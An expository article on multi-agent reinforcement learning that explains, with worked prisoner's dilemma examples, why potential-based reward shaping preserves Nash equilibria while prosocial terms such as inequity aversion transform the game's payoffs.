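# Prosocial reward terms as payoff transformations rather than policy-invariant shaping

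## Games, rewards and two kinds of added term

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that yields the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so one agent's reward depends on what the others do. Designers often add a term to each agent's reward. Some of these terms guide learning without changing the task. Others reward an agent for something the environment does not, such as a neighbour's reward or an even split, and researchers use them to get cooperation from agents that would otherwise exploit one another. Distinguishing the two kinds requires a few ideas from game theory.

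### Markov games and their rewards

The usual model is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the agent learns a policy that gives it a large expected long-run payoff. That payoff is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count less.

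In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in Harvest, a Markov game with five agents on a grid. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. The state includes the positions of the agents and the apples, so picking an apple rewards the picker immediately but moves every agent into a state with slightly less future reward available. A Markov game with only one state, in which the agents act once, reduces to a table of payoffs, called a matrix game.

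The reward of 1 for an apple is extrinsic, meaning that the environment assigns it. The agents in Hughes and colleagues' work learn from a subjective reward, which is the extrinsic reward plus whatever the designer adds. Suppose a designer deducts 0.25 each time an agent picks an apple while its neighbour has none. The extrinsic reward for that apple is still 1, but the agent's subjective reward is 0.75. The deduction doesn't change how apples grow or which moves the agents can make.

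The original and transformed games have the same states, actions and transitions, but the original game uses extrinsic rewards and the transformed game uses subjective rewards. *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the original game G and the transformed game G′. In G′, each agent's reward R is replaced by R + F, where F is the added term.

### Best responses, equilibria and dilemmas

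A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example in which Bill has a blue cap, Rose has a red one, and each would rather have the other's color. Both prefer two caps to one, and either cap to none. Each chooses whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Keeping his cap is Bill's best response whatever Rose does. If she gives hers away, he ends up with two caps instead of one by keeping his, and if she keeps hers, he ends up with one instead of none.

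The same idea applies to games with many states. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an agent whose partners follow fixed policies that depend only on the current state faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the optimal policy for that problem is exactly a best response. This equivalence fails while the partners are still learning, because the agent's problem changes as their policies change.

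A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. In Garrido-Merchán's version of this game, each gets 2 for meeting at their favourite event, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 for an evening apart. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, since whoever switches alone drops to 0, and so is both going to the football. In a third equilibrium, each picks an event at random with suitable odds and expects only 2/3, less than either person gets from a sure meeting at either event. A game can thus have several equilibria of very different quality, and reaching one does not guarantee a good outcome.

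In a social dilemma, individual incentives lead to an outcome worse for everyone than mutual cooperation. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of villagers with free access to a forest. Each villager profits from every extra tree they fell, but too much felling degrades the forest for all of them, and restraint by one villager does not stop the rest.

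### A prisoner's dilemma with numbers

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-agent example, and the exchange of caps has the same structure. In the version below, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so defecting is better by 2. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so defecting is better by 1. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation for Row, meaning that it gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Column.

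Mutual defection is the only equilibrium under these payoffs. From mutual cooperation, either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. When only one agent cooperates, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. From mutual defection, an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither switches.

Randomising does not help the agents avoid mutual defection. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is at least 1, so any policy that sometimes cooperates would earn more by cooperating less. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each agent 1, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 3.

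This argument applies only to a single play. If the same agents play repeatedly with no known last round, a policy can respond to defection by defecting in a later round, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash made this point in comments on the first experiment with the game, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the Rand Corporation in 1950.

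Other payoffs can also make a dilemma. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) define one by a list of inequalities. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection (here 3 against 1), more than being exploited (3 against 0), and more than an even chance of exploiting and being exploited (3 against an average of 2.5). There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it (5 against 3), or fear, when mutual defection pays more than being exploited (1 against 0). The prisoner's dilemma has both. The Stag Hunt also meets the definition. It has fear but no greed, and mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium under its original rewards.

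Leibo and colleagues apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies, because a Markov game has no single action that means cooperating. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while; a policy that fires often counts as defection. They trained mild policies where apples were plentiful or a hit removed an agent only briefly, and aggressive ones where apples were scarce and a hit removed an agent for long. Then they matched the policies against each other and put the average results into a two-by-two table, which was a prisoner's dilemma. A small matrix can therefore be a fair summary of some larger games, but it leaves out how hard each policy is to learn.

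### Two practices under one name

One reason to add a reward term is to speed up learning. An agent that earns a reward only at the exit of a large maze may wander for thousands of steps before it receives any signal. A designer can add a small reward for each step towards the exit. The task is still to get out, but the designer hopes the agent will learn it sooner. *ARMS* (2026), which presents an automatic method for multi-agent tasks with rare rewards, uses "reward shaping" in this sense, to mean a modification of the reward signal "to accelerate learning".

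Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to added rewards that were not potential-based. Potential-based shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends this guarantee to Nash equilibria.

Faster learning doesn't change which outcome the agents reach, and two agents that learn the prisoner's dilemma above perfectly will still defect. In larger games, the agents that Hughes and colleagues trained on extrinsic reward alone also failed to find socially beneficial outcomes, both in Harvest and in Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. A designer who wants a different outcome has to change something, and the reward is a convenient choice. *Integrated Altruistic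 and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives a typical motivation. Individual rewards in multi-agent systems are hard to design and can create unintended dilemmas, so researchers borrow mechanisms that social psychology and behavioural economics have described in people. The best-known are inequity aversion, which penalises unequal earnings, and social value orientation, which gives weight to other agents' payoffs.

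Hughes and colleagues write that inequity aversion helps by "changing the effective payoff structure experienced by agents". Changing payoffs in this way is also called reward shaping. Willis and colleagues use the phrase for any auxiliary reward with which designers encourage certain behaviours, and their examples include a bonus proportional to the group's mean reward and a penalty for earning less than average. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) counts inequity aversion and prosociality among the "reward shaping models" that "transformed agents' payoffs". *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) uses "reward shaping" in its subtitle for a guilt penalty, and it labels the comparison condition, where the weight on guilt is zero, the "selfish baseline".

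Both senses of "reward shaping" have been in use long enough that neither is a mistake. But a reader who knows the phrase from the 1999 theorem may assume that a guilt penalty, being reward shaping, leaves the underlying problem unchanged. A hint about the way out of a maze and a penalty for out-earning a neighbour are both written as R + F, and the training code can be identical, so neither the notation nor the code corrects this assumption. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, states that carefully constructed potentials can preserve equilibria, whereas arbitrary terms for individual agents "may alter strategic incentives".

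### The same game or another one

Adding a reward term leaves the states, actions and transitions unchanged, so whether the agents are still solving the same game depends on the payoffs. If the term leaves every agent's best responses unchanged, any cooperative equilibrium that training reaches was already an equilibrium of the original game, and the term at most helped the agents find it. If the term changes the best responses, the agents may be cooperating because the designer's rewards make cooperation the selfish choice. A learning curve cannot distinguish these cases, because in both it shows agents that used to defect and now cooperate.

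Comparing an agent's payoffs across its own actions, first without the added term and then with it, shows how the term changes the agent's incentives. The comparison holds the other agents' actions fixed and is repeated for each combination of actions they might take. Only differences between the agent's own actions matter, since the agent can choose only among those. In the prisoner's dilemma there are two such differences, the gain from defecting on a cooperator and the gain from defecting on a defector.

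| Term added to each agent's payoff | Gain from defecting on a cooperator | Gain from defecting on a defector |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +1 |
| 10, whatever happens | +2 | +1 |
| 0.5 for cooperating | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.5 for cooperating | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| The other agent's payoff | −1 | −3 |

The flat 10 raises every payoff equally, so it doesn't change the agents' incentives. A bonus b for cooperating lowers the gain from defecting to 2 − b against a cooperator and 1 − b against a defector. When b is 0.5, both gains are positive, so defection still dominates and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. When b is 1.5, the best response to a defector is to cooperate, but the best response to a cooperator is still to defect. Neither mutual defection nor mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, and if the agents do not randomise, the only equilibria have one agent cooperating and the other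 defecting. When b is above 2, cooperation dominates.

The last row shows an example from Garrido-Merchán in which each agent gets the sum of both payoffs. He calls the result "a different game with a different answer". Each agent now gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperation is the best response whatever the other agent does.

The bonus of 0.5 does not change the best responses in this table, but it would reverse them in a game where the reward for defection is only 0.3 higher than for cooperation. Such a term is still a payoff transformation, a change to the rewards that can alter which actions are best responses. The test should therefore account for the size of the gains as well as their sign.

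In a Markov game with many states, the comparison has to use the discounted long-run payoffs of whole policies. Rewards at single steps can be misleading, because a term may raise an agent's reward at one step and cancel that gain at a later one.

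## Why potential-based shaping leaves equilibria unchanged

Potential-based shaping works by this kind of cancellation. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which usually reflects a guess about how promising the state is. In the maze, the potential could rise as the exit gets nearer. Whenever the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives its extrinsic reward plus the term

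F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. A move to a state with a much higher potential earns a bonus, and a move back down incurs a charge.

Subtracting the potential of the state an agent leaves prevents it from accumulating shaping reward by going back and forth. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) recounts that agents in early experiments with added rewards could gain reward by returning to the same rewarding area many times, because they lost none by leaving it. Suppose an agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and back again, and γ is 0.9. The first move gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The second gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is worth −9 after one step of discounting, so the total for the round trip is zero.

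### How the terms cancel

The same thing happens along any path. The table below shows a three-step episode from the start state s₀ to the final state s₃.

| Step | Added term | Its value discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 1 | γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 2 | γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

In the right-hand column, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. For an episode of n steps whose extrinsic rewards have the discounted sum U, the shaped sum is

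U + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the initial state is determined before it acts, but it can influence γⁿΦ(sₙ), because its actions help determine where the episode ends. This second term is zero if the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero. In a game that never ends, the term approaches zero as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

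Every path from s₀ is then worth Φ(s₀) less than before. A policy's expected payoff is an average over the paths it might produce, so it also falls by Φ(s₀). Since this happens to every policy, the better of two policies stays better by the same margin. For example, if one policy earned 7 and another 5, and Φ(s₀) is 4, they now earn 3 and 1.

### From one agent to several

In the single-agent theorem of Ng and colleagues, a policy is optimal with a potential-based term exactly when it is optimal without it. This holds for any potential function, however badly chosen. In a maze, a potential that rewards moving away from the exit can slow an agent's learning, but it cannot make staying in the maze optimal. Ng and colleagues compare this result to one from utility theory, that positive linear transformations of rewards also preserve the optimal policy.

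With several agents, potential-based shaping preserves each agent's best responses. When the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from the return of every policy available to the remaining agent, so the ranking of those policies doesn't change. Because this is true of each agent, the same sets of policies are Nash equilibria with and without shaping. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, gave this proof and noted that it holds however many of the agents receive a shaping term.

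Lu, Schwartz and Givigi reached the same conclusion by another route in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. They used action values. An action value is the discounted payoff an agent expects if the agents take a given combination of actions in a state and follow their equilibrium policies afterwards. Shaping lowers agent i's action values in state s by the same amount, Φᵢ(s), for every combination of actions, so no agent gains a new reason to switch. Each agent can have its own potential Φᵢ. Grześ reads Devlin and Kudenko's theorem as covering only a potential that all the agents share, but the cancellation involves one agent's rewards at a time, so it does not require a shared potential.

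Devlin and Kudenko also showed why potential-based shaping can affect learning without changing the equilibria. Their proof concerns Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action in each state and corrects its estimates after every step. An agent with potential-based shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped agent whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both agents make the same corrections, so in any state their estimates differ by the same amount for every action. A rule that depends only on the differences between actions' estimates therefore makes the same choice for both. The potential acts as an initial guess that experience corrects. It can influence what the agents try early on, and so which of the original equilibria they reach, but it cannot add a new one.

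### What the necessity proof establishes

The results so far show that potential-based shaping is sufficient to preserve the equilibria. Lu and colleagues also proved that it is necessary, in the sense that if the terms are not potential-based, "there may exist" transitions and rewards for which an equilibrium of the transformed game is not an equilibrium of the original.

Their proof constructs such a game. Player 1 starts in state s₁ and can reach the final state s₃ either directly or through s₂. The other players' actions make no difference. A potential-based term with Φ(s₃) = 0 adds the same total, −Φ(s₁), on both routes. If a different term adds 1 more on the detour than on the direct route, Lu and colleagues set the original reward to half this difference, 0.5, for the direct route and to 0 for the detour. Adding the term then changes the better route from the direct one, by 0.5, to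 the detour, also by 0.5.

The proof takes a given term and constructs a game in which it does damage, so it doesn't show that the term does damage in the game the designer had in mind. The bonus of 0.5 for cooperating is not potential-based, yet mutual defection remained the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma above. Ng and colleagues qualify their single-agent result in the same way, saying that other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a Markov game with one agent.

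According to Grześ, a reward term with no potential still leaves the policy unchanged if the transition probabilities are known and the expected added reward is the same for every action in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of transformations that preserve the optimal policies of each task. The invariance theorem does not cover a non-potential term, but such a term may still leave the equilibria unchanged, so the designer has to check the game itself.

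In one of Devlin and Kudenko's experiments, adding rewards that were not potential-based changed the equilibria of a game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which ends with a reward of 9, and a risky branch, where the two agents must then choose the same action. A match gives 10 and a mismatch gives −10. No equilibrium of the original game ends in a mismatch, because the first agent could have taken the 9. The added rewards were 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for reaching the mismatched state. This made a mismatch worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, a match 20 and the safe branch 9 (leaving out a further reward for being in the start state, which was the same in every case), and the agents learned to mismatch. When the experiment instead used potential-based shaping with a high potential for the mismatched state, the agents never settled on mismatching.

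### A cooperation bonus that the agent pays back

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 shows how a prosocial shaping term cancels. Suppose a designer wants the agents to cooperate and gives the state that follows mutual cooperation a potential of 10. All other states, including the start and terminal states, have potential 0. After the agents act, one more step without choices ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

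When both agents cooperate, each receives 3 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 12 in that round. An agent that defects on a cooperator receives only 5, so cooperating with a cooperator gives the higher reward in that round. On the final step, however, each cooperating agent receives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is worth −9 at the start. Its total is therefore 12 − 9 = 3, the same as without shaping.

| Row's action, Column's action | Row's original payoff | With the full shaping term | Without the final subtraction |
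|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 + 9 − 9 = 3 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the full term, defection is still better by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. A larger potential doesn't change this. If it were 1,000 instead of 10, the agents would gain 900 and then lose 900.

The last column shows what happens if the designer leaves out the final subtraction, perhaps because the training code stops the episode one step early or skips the shaping term on the last move. Cooperating with a cooperator now earns 12, while defecting earns 5, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since cooperating with a defector earns 0 instead of 1. The prisoner's dilemma has become a Stag Hunt. The potential here is 10, but any potential above about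 2.2 would have the same effect, because the surviving bonus would be above 2.

### When the cancellation fails

Even when a shaping term has the right formula, its bonus cancels fully only if the potential depends on the state alone and is zero wherever an episode stops, and shaping and learning use the same discount factor.

If the potential also depended on the agent's current action, the term left over at the start would be −Φ(s₀, a₀) instead of a constant, and the agent could raise its payoff by choosing a first action a₀ with a low potential. Devlin and Kudenko expected that a similar guarantee could hold for potential-based advice, which extends potentials to depend on actions as well as states, but did not prove it.

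A potential that depends only on the state can still depend on what the agents did, because the state can include a record of their actions. In the example above, the state after the round records whether both cooperated. The shaped game should then be compared with an original game whose states include the same record. Agents that can see the record can also base their actions on it, so adding it may change the game even if the rewards stay the same.

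Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 proof also assumes that each state's potential is fixed. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), Devlin and Kudenko identified this as a limitation of the existing proofs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit them with extending the result to potentials that vary over time. The cancellation requires the potential added when the game enters a state to equal the potential subtracted when it leaves.

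A mismatch between the discount factor in the shaping term and the one agents learn with is easy to overlook. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents to take items through a simulated factory. They used a factor of 1 in the shaping term, but 0.95 for learning in most experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma example, these values would give each cooperating agent 10 after the round and subtract 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 at the end. The remaining 0.5 is too small to offset the gain of 2 from defecting. With a potential of 50, the remainder would be 2.5, making mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Remainders also accumulate over time, so an agent that stayed forever in states with potential 10 would keep 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 10.

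Ritz and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee requires a single value of γ, but judged the practical effect of the mismatch negligible in their case. In one scenario, which tested obedience to an emergency signal, they restored the guarantee's conditions by setting γ to 1 throughout and moving the agents to a final state with zero potential. Their design raises another difficulty because they dropped the factory's primary rewards and rewarded the agents only with differences in potential. Invariance is always relative to an original reward. If that reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, and they remain so when the added potential terms cancel completely.

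Terminal states need the most care because mistakes there can have large effects. Grześ gives an example with two goals. Reaching the first earns no reward and reaching the second earns 100, so an agent should prefer the second. If the first goal has potential 1,000, the second has potential 10, and the state just before them has potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the first goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

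Setting the terminal potential to zero while keeping the shaping term on the last move solves the problem, because that term then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. Omitting the shaping term on the last move is also an obvious repair, but it fails. Grześ proposed it in 2010 and explained in the 2017 paper that the misleading difference in potential can occur one step earlier, in the states that lead to the goals. This happens in the last column of the prisoner's dilemma table, where the 10 belongs to the state before the end.

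Grześ also showed that a non-zero terminal potential can add an equilibrium to a game. He used Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game but ended it after two moves, with a potential of M in the mismatched state and 0 everywhere else. Mismatching becomes an equilibrium if M is large enough. Without discounting, any M above 20 is enough, because the return for mismatching, M − 10, is then higher than the 10 for matching. He found that Devlin and Kudenko had not considered the terminal potential in their proof, and that Lu and colleagues had required it to be zero in theirs without explaining why.

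For this purpose, a terminal state is any state in which an episode stops, even if a time limit cuts it off. The potential must be zero when an episode stops in a state, but it can keep its usual value when another episode passes through that state. The exception is that, without discounting, all terminal states may share the same non-zero potential, because it adds the same amount to every episode's return. With discounting, this exception fails when episodes differ in length, because the agent can change the amount added by finishing sooner or later.

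Ma and colleagues recently followed the rule when they trained teams in a football simulator. Their potential measured how well an image of the pitch matched a written instruction about cooperative attacking play, as scored by a model trained on pairs of images and text. They set the potential of the last step to zero and claim that the Nash equilibria stay the same, even though the instruction describes cooperation.

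### A potential that measures inequality

A potential can also depend on fairness. Suppose the state records how much each of two agents has earned so far, and the potential is minus the gap between their totals. Both agents start with nothing, so the potential starts at 0. It falls whenever the gap widens, which makes the shaping term look like a penalty for inequality.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with the extra step at the end and γ = 0.9, if Row defects on a cooperator, Row gets 5 and Column gets 0, so the potential of the next state is −5. Row's shaped reward in that round is 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0.5, much less than the 3 it would have received for cooperating. If the terminal potential is zero, the last step gives Row 0 − (−5) = 5, which is worth 4.5 at the start. Row's total is therefore 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, its original payoff. Column recovers its own 4.5 in the same way, so both players'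 total payoffs are the same as in the original game.

If the terminal state keeps the potential of −5, the last step gives Row only 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting. Row's total is then 5 − 0.81 × 5 = 0.95, and the exploited Column's total is −4.05. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 3, since there is no gap. Defecting on a cooperator now lowers Row's payoff from 3 to 0.95, so mutual cooperation has become an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because it gives each agent 1, while cooperating with a defector gives −4.05.

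The remaining term is a penalty on final inequality, with weight γⁿ for an episode of n steps. Penalties for earlier gaps still cancel. If Row earned 5 more than Column in one round and Column caught up in the next, neither would incur a net penalty. The usual inequity-aversion penalties, by contrast, apply as inequality arises and are never reversed.

In a long episode, an error in the terminal potential can change incentives near the end while barely affecting the early game. With γ at 0.99 and 1,000 steps, discounting multiplies the final gap by about 0.00004 for an agent at the start, but by about 0.9 for an agent ten steps from the end.

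### Harmless changes in one-shot games

Potential-based shaping is designed for games that move between states. In a one-shot game, other changes are also safe. If u is a player's payoff in some outcome, the change replaces it with

αu + c,

where α is a positive number that stays the same for all of that player's payoffs, and c may vary with the other players' actions but not with the player's own. This is a positive affine transformation. Tewolde and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, illustrate it with payoffs in dollars. Player 1's best responses do not change if all her payoffs are multiplied by 5, or if she receives 10 dollars more in every outcome where player 2 plays his third strategy.

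In the prisoner's dilemma, defection remains dominant for Row even if we double Row's payoffs and add 10 whenever Column cooperates. Against a cooperator, Row now gets 16 for cooperating and 20 for defecting. Against a defector, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Row's advantage from mutual cooperation over mutual defection rises from 2 to 14, but Row cannot obtain the extra 10 through its own choice. A seemingly prosocial reward that each agent receives when its neighbour cooperates therefore gives no agent a reason to cooperate in a single round.

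Potential-based shaping leaves equilibria unchanged for the same reason. The agent that receives the constant −Φ(s₀) cannot control it, and the same is true of the amount c in a single round. But if the game continues, Row's action now can change what Column does later, so a reward for Column's cooperation may give Row a reason to encourage it.

Tewolde and Conitzer asked whether any other change leaves equilibria unchanged in every game. They considered separable transformations, which replace a player's payoff in each outcome with a function of that payoff alone. The function may differ between players and between outcomes, and it need not be continuous. They proved that a separable transformation must be positive affine to preserve the Nash equilibria of every game, or to preserve every player's best responses in every game.

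The proof begins with a game in which every outcome pays every player the same amount, so every combination of actions is an equilibrium. If a transformation treated two of a player's own actions differently, one would become better than the other, and some of those combinations would no longer be equilibria. The bonus of 0.5 for cooperating has this effect, since it makes cooperation the only best response in that game.

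Next, Tewolde and Conitzer give every player but one a constant payoff. Any action is then a best response for those players, so the equilibria depend only on the remaining player's best responses, and a transformation that preserves the equilibria must preserve those best responses too. The rest of the proof shows that the transformation's functions must map equal differences in payoff to equal differences, so their graphs are straight lines with the same slope.

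A nonlinear transformation can change a game's equilibria even when it preserves the order of the payoffs. In the opera-or-football game, each player gets 2 for meeting at their preferred event, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 for not meeting. Squaring these payoffs gives 4, 1 and 0, and meeting at either event remains a pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, however, the football fan must choose the opera with the probability that makes the opera fan indifferent between the two events, and squaring lowers that probability from 1/3 to 1/5.

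The theorem concerns transformations that preserve equilibria in every game, and many others may preserve them in a particular game. It also covers only separable transformations, where the change to a player's payoff depends only on that player's own payoff. Tewolde and Conitzer give an example of a non-separable transformation, which finds strictly dominated actions and replaces their payoffs with a large negative number. It preserves the Nash equilibria of every game, although it is not positive affine and can change best responses. It is not separable because finding the dominated actions requires the whole table of payoffs.

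They also show how best responses can change while the equilibrium stays the same. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If Column's payoff for defecting on a cooperator is lowered from 3 to 1, Column's best response to a cooperating Row becomes cooperation. But Row still defects whatever Column does, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

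A term that adds another player's payoff, or penalises the difference between two payoffs, also falls outside the theorem. Adding the other agent's payoff made cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma above. But in a game where both agents always receive the same payoff, the same term doubles every payoff and changes no incentive, and a penalty on the difference is always zero. Tewolde (2021), in an earlier version of the paper under the same title, wrote that anyone who wants to preserve equilibria without a positive affine transformation must either use properties of the particular game or consider another kind of transformation.

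Tewolde and Conitzer proved that deciding whether two three-player games have the same best responses is co-NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. They cite a 2008 result by Ye Du that comparing the Nash equilibria of two-player games is equally hard. For two-by-two games, though, comparing each player's gains from switching actions is enough to tell whether the best responses are the same.

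## How inequity-aversion and social-value terms rewrite a game

The prosocial terms that designers usually add do not cancel over an episode, so whether they change the equilibria depends on the weights and on the game's payoffs. The idea behind these terms comes from social psychology. In 1978, Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed, as part of their interdependence theory, that people who depend on each other transform the payoffs of their situation before acting on them. The given matrix holds each person's outcomes as that person would value them without regard to anyone else. Each person then transforms these values according to how they feel about the other's outcomes, and the resulting effective matrix guides what they do.

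*Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of two partners who want to go to the cinema together but prefer different films. Their tastes in film make up the given matrix. If one cares about the other's enjoyment, giving way may be the better choice in the effective matrix. Van Lange and colleagues list five transformations from the theory, and the table below applies each in its pure form to Row's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1.

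| What Row maximises | Both cooperate | Row alone cooperates | Row alone defects | Both defect | Row's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (the given matrix) | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect |
| Joint payoff | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Equality (minus the gap) | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | Do what Column does |
| Column's payoff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Lead over Column | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | Defect |
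| Harm to Column (minus Column's payoff) | −3 | −5 | 0 | −1 | Defect |

Maximising the joint payoff and minimising the payoff gap both sound prosocial, but they require different actions from Row when Column defects. Most of the differences between the reward terms below result from this one.

For Kelley and Thibaut, a transformation describes a person, and psychologists infer it from behaviour. Van Lange and colleagues report an experiment by Batson and Ahmad in which participants played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after learning that the other player had already defected. Some participants also read about the other player's recent break-up and were asked to imagine how she felt. Of these, 45% cooperated. Very few did in the comparison groups, in line with the rates of 5% or less in earlier studies. Everyone had the same given matrix, so the participants must have valued the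 outcomes differently.

In machine learning, a designer chooses the transformation and writes it into the reward. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) compares the environment's reward to the given matrix, which is the original game, and the reward an agent learns from to the effective matrix, which is the transformed game. In psychology, the effective matrix is a hypothesis that a person's choices can refute. Here the designer sets it, so if cooperation is a best response in it, that is because of the weights the designer picked.

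### A penalty for unequal earnings

The usual formula for inequity aversion comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted a single model that could explain why people share in some experiments and behave selfishly in others. If player i earns xᵢ and player j earns xⱼ, player i's utility in a two-player game is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

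The first penalty, weighted by α, applies when a player is behind, and the second, weighted by β, applies when it is ahead, so at most one applies at a time. With more than two players, player i averages the penalties from its comparisons with each of the others. Hughes and colleagues smooth each agent's rewards over time, then use the same expression as a subjective reward.

Fehr and Schmidt restrict the weights to values they find plausible in people. They assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. A player with β = 1 would throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which they consider very implausible. They also assume that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They put no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would give up a dollar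 to make someone who is ahead lose 1.25 dollars, and they think some people are like this.

In the prisoner's dilemma, only the two unequal outcomes change.

| Row's action, Column's action | Original payoff | With inequity aversion | With α = β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 − 5β | 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | −5α | −3 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

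Cooperating with a cooperator is a best response if 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, that is, if β ≥ 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating earns −5α and defecting earns 1, so defection is better by 1 + 5α for all permitted weights. Mutual defection gives both agents the same payoff and so incurs no penalty, whereas an agent that switches to cooperation alone falls behind. Once β is above 0.4, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, with mutual cooperation and mutual defection both equilibria.

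The threshold of 0.4 is the gain from defecting on a cooperator (2) divided by the lead it creates (5). Multiplying all the payoffs by 10 or adding 10 to each does not change it. In a prisoner's dilemma where the gain is larger relative to the lead, the threshold for β is higher.

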